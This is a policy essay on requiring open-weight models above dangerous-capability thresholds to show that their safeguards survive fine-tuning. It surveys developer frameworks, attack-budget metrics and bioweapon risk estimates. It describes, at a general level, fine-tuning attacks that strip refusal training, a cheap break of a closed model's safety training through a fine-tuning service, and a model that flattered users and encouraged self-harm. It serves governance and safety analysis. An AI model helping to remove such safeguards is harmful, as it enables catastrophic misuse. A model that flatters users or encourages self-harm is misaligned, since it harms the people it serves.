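# Tying tamper-resistance release requirements to dangerous capability thresholds

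## Open weights, removable safeguards and the proposed rule

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This gives researchers and businesses free use of a costly technology, but it also lets malicious users retrain the model to remove the safeguards its developer built in to prevent misuse. One proposal would require developers to show, before release, that a model's safeguards survive such retraining. The requirement would apply only to models whose abilities in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, cross a set threshold.

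The proposal combines two existing ideas, capability thresholds and tamper resistance. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. Several AI companies already use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. Tamper resistance, also called durability, is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the model's parameters.

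### What a release involves

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that training adjusts until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Current models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the trained model without paying that cost.

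Developers can offer different levels of access to a model. Some offer it only through their own application or through an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Some also let customers retrain the model on the company's servers without giving them the weights. Developers give up that control when they release the weights openly. These releases usually aren't open source in the traditional sense, because the training data and code stay private. Many developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence does little to stop a determined user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

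Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly, users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers adapt the model to languages and professions that large companies neglect. These benefits are considerable, and postponing or losing them counts against any rule that delays or blocks a release.

An open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and reports that the model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from one hosting site alone. Hosting sites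 such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but existing copies keep working and circulating. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version.

### Why safeguards come off

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of chosen examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a hospital on medical notes. Deliberately using fine-tuning to undo a safeguard or restore a hazardous ability is called a fine-tuning attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's safety training unintentionally, without the user noticing.

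A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, have staff watch for patterns of abuse, and close offenders' accounts. These safeguards don't constrain someone who runs open weights on a private computer and can leave the filters out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) nonetheless recommends shipping filters with open models, because they prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users.

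Refusal training is built into the weights, so a user cannot leave it out, but it protects little better than safeguards that a user can. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge intact. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes it as a thin layer of behaviour on top of that knowledge. Some developers now accept this in their own testing. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and measured what those versions could do. It concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release.

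An attacker need not have the skill to do this personally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguish four types of actor:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and do not touch the weights;
- skilled developers with a single multi-chip machine;
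- professional teams capable of full retraining;
- well-resourced actors whose money, data and expertise match a developer's own.

They stress that these groups interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A test modelled on the typical user would therefore underestimate the risk, because one capable person can make a modified model available to many others.

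Developers have three main ways of building a safeguard into the weights:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.
- Tamper-resistant training and unlearning suppress a hazardous ability in a trained model and try to make it hard to restore.
- Filtering of pretraining data removes hazardous material from the text a model first learns from, so that it never acquires the knowledge.

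Filtering has so far held up best against fine-tuning, although a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user supplies in a prompt or through a search tool. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make removing them sufficiently burdensome. Because durability is a matter of degree, a rule about it needs a unit of measurement.

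### How to count durability

Researchers most often count training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once. Others count tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), computing operations or dollars.

A count of fine-tuning steps is hard to interpret without the batch size. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, models with about 7 billion parameters that were pretrained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or 30,000 tokens a step. A laboratory that used batches ten times as large would get through the same text in 1,000 steps, and its safeguard would look ten times weaker if measured in steps.

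The cost of training on a given number of tokens depends on the size of the model. By the usual approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens need about a hundred times more computation on a 700-billion-parameter model than on a 7-billion one. The increase in the attack's cost may be less than a hundredfold, because larger models learn from fewer examples and may recover a lost ability in fewer steps. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, reports no published measurement of how durability changes with model size. Its own estimate for the 10,000 steps is about $200. Casper and colleagues suggest that an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Both estimates are rough, but under either one, thousands of training steps would be cheap.

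Dollar figures go out of date as computing gets cheaper, and they tend to cover only computing, while a real attacker also needs suitable data and someone who knows how to use it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining the data is much of an obstacle. Lack of skill is probably becoming less of an obstacle, since AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. Results also depend on the attacker's settings, such as how far each step moves the weights, so a safeguard that withstands one configuration for thousands of steps may fail quickly under another.

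The quantity that matters for policy is the circumvention cost, the least an attacker must spend to recover a hazardous capability from a safeguarded model. Because the capability returns gradually during an attack, measuring this cost requires someone to decide how much recovery counts as failure. Testers track the recovery with question sets, which are an imperfect proxy for real-world danger.

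### The rule and its four parts

Under the proposed rule, when a model's ability in a hazard domain reaches a given tier, its developer may publish the weights only if the safeguards prevent any attack within a given budget from recovering that ability. A hazard domain is a field of possible catastrophic misuse, and a tier is a band between two capability thresholds.

The rule can also take a more exact form. For one domain and one tier, let *U* be the ability the model would have without its safeguards, *T* the threshold, *B* the attack budget and *P* the pass mark. Then:

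If *U* ≥ *T*, every modified version of the model that an attacker can produce for *B* or less must show an ability below *P*.

Suppose a regulator defines a tier for biological weapons at which a model can guide a novice through work that normally takes a trained specialist. It sets a testing budget of, say, $100,000 for computing, data and labour, and sets the pass mark at the level of models already in circulation. A developer whose model reached the tier would give the full weights to a testing team with that budget. If the team could not push the model above that level, the developer could publish the weights.

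The trigger is the measurable fact that brings a model under the requirement. It might be an evaluation result, as in the example, or something easier to observe, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An evaluation has to measure what a model can do despite its refusals, because otherwise a knowledgeable model that declined every question would be rated harmless.

The hazard domain determines what the safeguard must protect. Removing a model's knowledge of virology does not reduce its ability to break into computer networks, so a result in one domain does not carry over to another.

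How strict the rule is depends mostly on the attack budget. Because any safeguard gives way eventually, a rule with no limit on the attacker's spending would amount to a ban on open release above the threshold. With a budget of a few dollars, almost any model would pass. Testers also cannot fully check the formal version, because it covers "every" attack. Casper and colleagues point out that trying all possible attacks would take a prohibitive amount of computing, and that safeguards which resist some attacks fail against others. A pass therefore shows only that a particular team could not defeat the safeguards with the methods it tried.

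The pass mark can be absolute or relative, and developers have used both kinds. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before release and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Thinking Machines compared its altered Inkling models with open-weight models already available and found that they gave no additional help with weapons or cyberattacks. The relative standard measures marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible. This standard becomes more lenient as stronger models come out, and a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

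Both companies tested whether their model was dangerous with its refusals removed, found that it was not, and published it. Under the rule, a model with that result would fall below the danger threshold, and the durability requirement would not apply. Neither exercise was therefore quite the test the rule demands. The harder case is a model that is dangerous without its safeguards and whose developer wants to rely on them.

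### Whether anyone has adopted the rule

As of early December 2026, no known law or developer framework states the full rule with a numerical attack budget for each tier. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for open-weight release and proposed a similar approach, with tiers of openness tied to demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also argues for stricter release conditions on more advanced models, but neither proposal sets an attack budget.

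The closest legislative text to the proposed rule in the United States is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and its referral to two committees on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds they choose themselves. It lists the release of weights among the changes that can trigger a catastrophic risk assessment.

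| | Trigger | Hazard domains | Attack budget | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Warning and prohibition lines, applied more strictly to open weights | Cyber, biological, chemical and others | Four types of attacker, no figures | Risk "broadly acceptable", including for modified versions |
| Thinking Machines | No fixed threshold | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Fine-tuning to remove refusals, no figure given | No material risk beyond existing open models |
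| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, then the developer's own thresholds | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | None in the definitions or framework duties | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |

Tse and colleagues come closest to proposing the full rule. They call for worst-case tests on deliberately modified weights and sort models into green (full release), yellow (restricted or staged release) and red (suspension) zones. They also make the remaining risk of a release depend largely on whether safety training will survive further training. But this durability is one consideration in their overall judgement, and they don't specify how large an attack a yellow-zone model must withstand. For that zone they rely mainly on limiting access. Their example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which went to vetted security partners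 first and became downloadable only after safety evaluations. Thinking Machines describes its approach as "not a complete release standard" and leaves open what evidence should be required each time access is widened.

The FRONTIER Act could gain a durability test later, because it would direct a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the Act's sponsors, describes that rulemaking power as narrow (2026). According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for providers of the riskiest openly licensed models to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing. Adversarial testing can mean only trying hostile prompts on an unmodified model, which reveals little about what happens after someone retrains it.

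## Why make the requirement depend on capability

The argument for limiting the durability requirement to models above a capability threshold is that durable safeguards prevent some harm but take money and time and can make a model less useful. A regulator should demand them only where the harm they prevent is likely to outweigh these drawbacks.

### Comparing the costs

For a given model, let *H* be the added harm it would make possible without safeguards, *s* the share of that harm a durable safeguard would stop, and *C* the cost of the requirement. The requirement is worth imposing when:

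*H* × *s* > *C*

*H* includes only marginal risk. *s* is roughly the share of attackers who would fail or give up, weighted by the damage they would do. *s* excludes attackers whom ordinary, removable safeguards would stop anyway. *C* includes the expense of testing, the delay to release, and any useful ability lost along with the hazardous one. For example, a model that knows less virology is less help to a vaccine researcher.

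Suppose, purely for illustration, that the requirement costs $20 million per model and a durable safeguard prevents 40% of the harm a model would add. For a strong model that would add $2 billion of expected harm, the safeguard prevents $800 million, or forty times its cost. For a weak model that would add $1 million, it prevents $400,000, and even a perfect safeguard would prevent only $1 million of harm at a cost of $20 million. The threshold belongs at $50 million of added harm, where the safeguard's benefit equals its cost.

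Regulators cannot observe *H* before a release, so they use hazardous capability as a proxy. This works only if harm rises faster with capability than the losses from the requirement do, since more capable models are also more useful and delaying them sacrifices more benefit. The capability level at which the requirement becomes worthwhile also changes. Better or cheaper safeguards lower it. As comparable models spread, each additional release adds less harm, so a fixed threshold becomes stricter than its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that estimating how a release will change risk is complex and depends on context.

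*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works out a fuller version of this comparison. It assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip default safeguards from open weights, so the safeguards deter only opportunists. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13% less useful to defenders. Counting only those two effects, safeguards do more good than harm if opportunistic misuse does more than about a fifth as much damage as defenders prevent by using the model.

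Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model behind a controlled service was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations with the least misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they show little more than a direction, but that direction supports stricter conditions where potential misuse is greater.

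### What an unsafeguarded release might cost

Some of the largest published estimates of *H* concern biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) then asked, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could give amateurs this help with bioweapons.

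Greenblatt estimated that open models at this level would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which no such model is open and closed models have strong safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much deadlier outbreak. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent.

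Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would as closed services. He doubts that they would, so he considers release harmful on balance when counting only these direct effects.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the costs, because he expects open weights to reduce the risk of humans losing control of much more powerful AI. For safety work, outside researchers can retrain open models and examine their internals. Open release also makes the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

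The result depends on these last figures. Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open release would need to lower that toll by one part in 16,000 to offset a year of bioweapon deaths. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and open release could raise the toll instead. Greenblatt accepts that open models might also help outsiders advance AI capabilities, which he thinks is probably bad. His conclusion would change if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks competently, and the benefits of open release would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

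He would also expect open release to be harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research or can survive and copy themselves without human help. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open models, argues that current ones are not about to start improving themselves, partly because AI research needs enormous computing power.

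Greenblatt declines to campaign for these releases and advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against them. But he guesses that filtering out virology data, or robustly removing the knowledge after training, might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which on his figures would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year. He thinks such safeguards are easily worthwhile. His argument for openness is therefore an argument against a ban, and it counts against a durability rule only if the test is so hard that no safeguard can pass it.

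Other estimates are lower but do not change this conclusion. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only lone attackers and very small groups. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning an attack. He estimated that, without further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000, which includes Greenblatt's number. Preventing even half of the 12,000 additional deaths would justify spending far more than filtering and testing cost.

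A survey summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* supports the same conclusion. The median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with a combination of closed weights, protection against hostile prompts and screening of DNA orders. The survey therefore shows that experts think the risk is manageable, but not how much of the reduction open weights with durable safeguards would achieve.

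### Three positions on open weights

Özcan and colleagues argue for a conditional rule. They object to judging all open models under one label, noting that some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others. They would leave most models fully open. Above a safety threshold, developers could offer downloads only to credentialed researchers, as medical databases do, or let people work with a model in a controlled environment without handing over the weights. If no arrangement makes a model safe, its developer should not release it. This rule places the burden on models with a large *H* and preserves the benefits of openness for the rest.

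The main difficulty is that the condition may be impossible to meet. Özcan and colleagues describe tamper-resistant training and unlearning as early-stage. If no safeguard passes at the upper tiers, the durability rule becomes a ban there, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to some models. Commey also objects that a capability threshold makes sense as a trigger but leaves out too much to be the whole rule. A regulator might rightly treat two models of equal ability differently if attackers can easily find a substitute for one, or if defenders would make much better use of the other. This is a good reason to let regulators consider more than a test score, but they still need a trigger.

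A stricter alternative would apply the durability requirement to every open-weight model. The best argument for it is that developers can misjudge a model's capability and cannot recall the weights after release, so a universal requirement would protect against models that prove more dangerous than their tests suggested. It would also cover harms that catastrophe thresholds ignore, such as sexual deepfakes. Commey's finding that even removable safeguards can be worthwhile lends it some support.

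But the same analysis shows that friction outweighs deterrence when misuse is very low. Removable safeguards also deter fewer people once copies without them circulate, and Transformer reports hundreds of such copies for gpt-oss alone. Requiring real durability would avoid this weakness but cost much more. A testing bill that is minor for a large company could exceed a university project's whole budget. Setting the threshold somewhat low, to allow for measurement error, is a less expensive way to deal with misjudged capability. A separate argument for setting it lower for open models than for closed ones is that nobody can withdraw published weights.

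Opponents of restricting weights say that both approaches regulate the wrong thing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives make risk harder to see, because users turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Poorer countries lose the most, because few can train their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. He also points out that researchers spent less than $0.20 to break a closed model's safety training through its developer's own fine-tuning service.

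Gomes would govern the chips instead, starting with hardware that keeps verifiable records of large training runs. That would do little about fine-tuning attacks in the near term. Existing chips would keep running outside the scheme for years, and recording only large runs would probably miss the modifications that need little compute, which he considers most dangerous. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can at least inspect the training data and refuse a customer.

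Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, which are the cases a threshold is meant to isolate. Many of the small models that poorer countries run on ordinary servers would fall below the threshold, at least for now. But OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says that, at the present pace, even small open models may reach the company's "High" danger level. Safe releases will then probably need new methods, it says, such as ways to prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

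In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the risks of open models without restricting the models then available. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, and too little to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It also feared that a prohibition would cut off the research needed to settle the question. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but the evidence has since changed. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had not expected until after 2030.

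Industry now argues that open weights help defenders. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Nvidia that Meta, Microsoft and more than twenty other organisations signed, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside scrutiny makes models safer. The argument about defenders is most persuasive for cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it quickly.

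The letter's argument is weaker for biology. Anthropic replied in July 2026 that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing defenses could take years. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter's case against prohibition also doesn't settle whether the most capable models should have to pass a durability test before release.

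The objection about international competition is harder to answer. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) warns that American restrictions would leave developers around the world building on foreign models. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most capable open models are already Chinese, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading ones trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability. A foreign model with the same hazardous ability reduces the harm that a later American release adds, which supports adjusting the threshold as comparable models appear. The competition argument has little force for a model that would be the first to introduce a new level of danger.

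### Gradual risk and sudden duties

Any threshold treats similar models differently. If two models score one point apart on a virology test, one developer may face months of attack testing while the other faces none. Yet the risk does not jump at the threshold. In Righetti's analysis, risk depends on how many people could make a virus, so every additional percentage point of graduates with that ability adds some danger.

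The jump in obligations at a threshold does little damage if the regulator sets the threshold where the harm prevented roughly equals the cost of the duty, because a model just below it escapes a duty that was barely worth imposing. A single threshold causes problems when it triggers a duty designed for the most dangerous models. It overburdens moderately risky models if it is set low and leaves them without safeguards if it is set high.

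Using several tiers reduces this problem because the duty can increase with the danger. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a light duty costs $20 million and stops 40% of the added harm, while a heavy one costs $200 million and stops 80%. If the heavy duty is the only option, it is worthwhile once the added harm reaches $250 million. If both are available, the light duty is worthwhile from $50 million, and moving up to the heavy one is worthwhile only from $450 million.

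| Added harm without safeguards | Net benefit with one heavy duty from $250m | Net benefit with a light duty from $50m and a heavy one from $450m |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $0 | $0 |
| $100m | $0 | $20m |
| $240m | $0 | $76m |
| $300m | $40m | $100m |
| $1,000m | $600m | $600m |

Tiers improve on a single threshold only in the middle of the range, where a single threshold requires either too little tamper resistance or too much. Adding more tiers would make the steps between requirements smaller, but each boundary needs a capability test precise enough to place models on the correct side. Current risk estimates are too rough for fine distinctions. The top of Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths is about 250 times the bottom, so the evidence can probably support no more than two or three tiers.

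A middle tier can also limit access instead of demanding stronger safeguards, as Z.AI did when it gave GLM-5.3 to security partners first. Commey calculates that if defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers take three months on average to find a substitute, a one-year head start for defenders succeeds only about 11% of the time. Extending the head start indefinitely barely helps, because attackers usually find their substitute first. A regulator who wants to require staged release in the middle tier therefore needs evidence of how fast defenders can act, and a fixed waiting period alone may achieve very little.

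## Capability thresholds in developer frameworks

Several large AI developers have already written rough versions of the tiers that a durability rule needs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broadly agreed on which dangers to cover. All three included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and models that act autonomously. Developers say less about open weights, and readers often have to infer from more general duties what crossing a threshold means for publishing them.

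### How developers build a threshold

A developer starts with an outcome it wants to prevent and writes a threat scenario describing who might cause that outcome and how. It then sets the threshold at the level of help from a model that would make the scenario realistic. Nobody can test whether a model meets the threshold by staging a real attack, so the developer chooses evaluations as a substitute, decides which scores count as a warning, and specifies what it must do if a model reaches them.

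The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains an unusually concrete example. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or large financial losses. In the scenario, an AI system contributes substantially to breaking into an organisation with ordinary defences, for much less money or time than attackers would need without advanced AI. Abilities such as mapping a complex network and planning an intrusion without setting off alarms would enable this.

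Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises, each with a single target and few defences. It scores them by pass@10, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that stays below 75% in every category counts as "moderate or lower" risk and needs no harder tests for this scenario. The cut-off is more cautious than it looks. If *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt, and is the same for every exercise, a model reaches the cut-off when:

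1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ ≥ 0.75

This gives a *p* of about 0.13, so a model that fails 87% of its attempts still moves on to harder tests. Meta provisionally rates such a model high risk and holds back the planned deployment until those tests are complete. The high rating stands if, for example, the model compromises a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering standard detection tools, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

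Meta and OpenAI limit their thresholds to harms that general-purpose AI makes newly possible. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that does not become more lenient with each release, as a comparison with the latest open models would.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The thresholds do not depend on the amounts of training compute that trigger legal duties, which OpenAI covers in a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

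| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with laboratory tools and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
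| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

Before deploying a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

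OpenAI does not forbid publishing the weights of a High model. It treats releasing weights as a change in deployment that can make earlier safety reports out of date, and it says testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will be released. The obstacle to release is OpenAI's requirement that misuse be controlled. It accepts three arguments that this requirement is met: users cannot get hazardous help out of the model, monitors catch those who do, or only trustworthy people have access. After an open release nobody monitors or vets the users, so the safeguards inside the model have to control misuse on their own.

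OpenAI lists unlearning and filtering training data among the measures that could support such a claim. It also suggests recording how often expert attackers succeed with a given level of resources. This is a first step toward an attack budget, but OpenAI gives no figure.

A High rating also requires strong protection against theft of the weights, and publishing them would defeat the purpose of that protection. A developer could meet both requirements by keeping the full model private and publishing a version without the hazardous ability, if attackers could not easily restore it. OpenAI did not have to show this for gpt-oss, which stayed below High even after adversarial fine-tuning.

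Another clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer's model is open and has no durable safeguards, so the main constraint would be OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

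OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) illustrates what the Critical level involves in practice. In early August, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI isolated its testing environments, strengthened the protection of the weights, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and paused work that did not yet meet the new standards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

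According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. All the precautions taken for Astra depend on holding the weights, so none would work after an open release. The Preparedness Framework's Critical level currently effectively rules out such a release, though OpenAI plans to revise the framework.

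### Meta's conditions for open release

Meta has published open models for years, so it has more reason to plan for them. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that in August the company planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

Meta rates a model as moderate, high or critical risk for a particular deployment, so the same model could be moderate risk as a hosted service and high risk as a download. A model is high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. It is critical risk if it could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned deployment. It is also critical risk if continued development alone could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. At either level, Meta will deploy the model only with proven safeguards that reduce the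 risk to moderate.

For an open release, Meta adds fine-tuning to its capability tests, including training in the hazardous field to estimate the most the model could do. When Meta checks whether the safeguards are strong enough, it assumes an adversary can retrain the model. Moving a model from closed to open release also calls for an updated public report.

These commitments come close to the durability rule. They allow the open-weight release of a high-risk model if its safeguards keep the risk moderate against someone who can retrain it. Meta describes its adversaries as competent and motivated and says it may take monetary cost into account, but it sets no attack budget specifying how much retraining the safeguards must withstand.

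Meta's one numerical standard for safeguards measures refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. In Meta's example for biology, a model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta may raise these figures for riskier deployments. For an open release, it would need an equivalent figure for what the model can do after a fine-tuning attack of a stated size.

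### A framework written for open weights

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI applies only to open models near or at the frontier in risky fields. It borrows its basic thresholds from a broader framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines give early warning of them. The authors then adjust these lines for open release by considering four dimensions:

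- **Deployment environment** is where a model runs and under what oversight. Once the weights are public, that could be a hospital, a bank or an unregulated private project.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever might cause harm. It includes malicious users, integration mistakes and misbehaviour by the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without additional safeguards. For open weights, assessors should consider what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. They should pay most attention to abilities without which an attack would fail.
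- **Societal resilience** is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example through secure software, screening of DNA orders and public education.

A model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from the environment, the threat sources and the capability exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want assessors to make an overall judgement rather than test each dimension separately. This suits a voluntary framework, because a score on a virology test doesn't show who will use a model or how prepared their targets are. It would be a weak basis for a legal duty, because two developers could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold. Tse and colleagues accept that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model.

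The judgement puts a model in one of three zones:

- In the **green zone**, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for versions that others might modify, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer may publish the full weights, with documentation and basic safety practices, and should watch for harm afterwards.
- In the **yellow zone**, the risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take further measures. The developer can open access in stages, admit vetted researchers and auditors, approve individual downloads, or offer the model through an API while it evaluates a release of the weights.
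- In the **red zone**, the model has crossed a red line and the developer suspends or postpones release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a model turns out to belong here after publication, only measures by others, such as hosting platforms, remain.

Tamper resistance matters most at the border between green (full release) and yellow (restricted release). A model that would be dangerous without its safeguards can be green only if those safeguards survive modification. Developers therefore have a reason to invest in tamper resistance, since improving it could move a model from yellow to green.

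But Tse and colleagues set no attack budget, so they leave the border of the green zone undefined. Depending on which modified versions of a model count, the zone could exclude every model that is dangerous without its safeguards or admit many of them. They want assessors to report wide uncertainty about the remaining risk, which is honest, but a developer still needs to know which attacks to test.

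They also describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release. This overlooks pretraining data filtering, which they elsewhere call one of the most durable defences. An assessor who looked only at refusals and other training added at the end would underrate the safety of a model that had never learned the hazardous material.

### A lower line for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. They compare a closed model as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring, to an open model as released. Testing an open model as released doesn't measure the abilities that fine-tuning could add, and open weights also reach more people, in more settings, beyond the developer's control.

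The argument combines two adjustments that are better kept apart. Let *A* be the open model's measured ability as released, *g* the ability an attacker could add by modifying it, *T* the threshold for a closed model, and *m* an extra margin for the wider exposure. The open model crosses the line when:

*A* + *g* ≥ *T* − *m*

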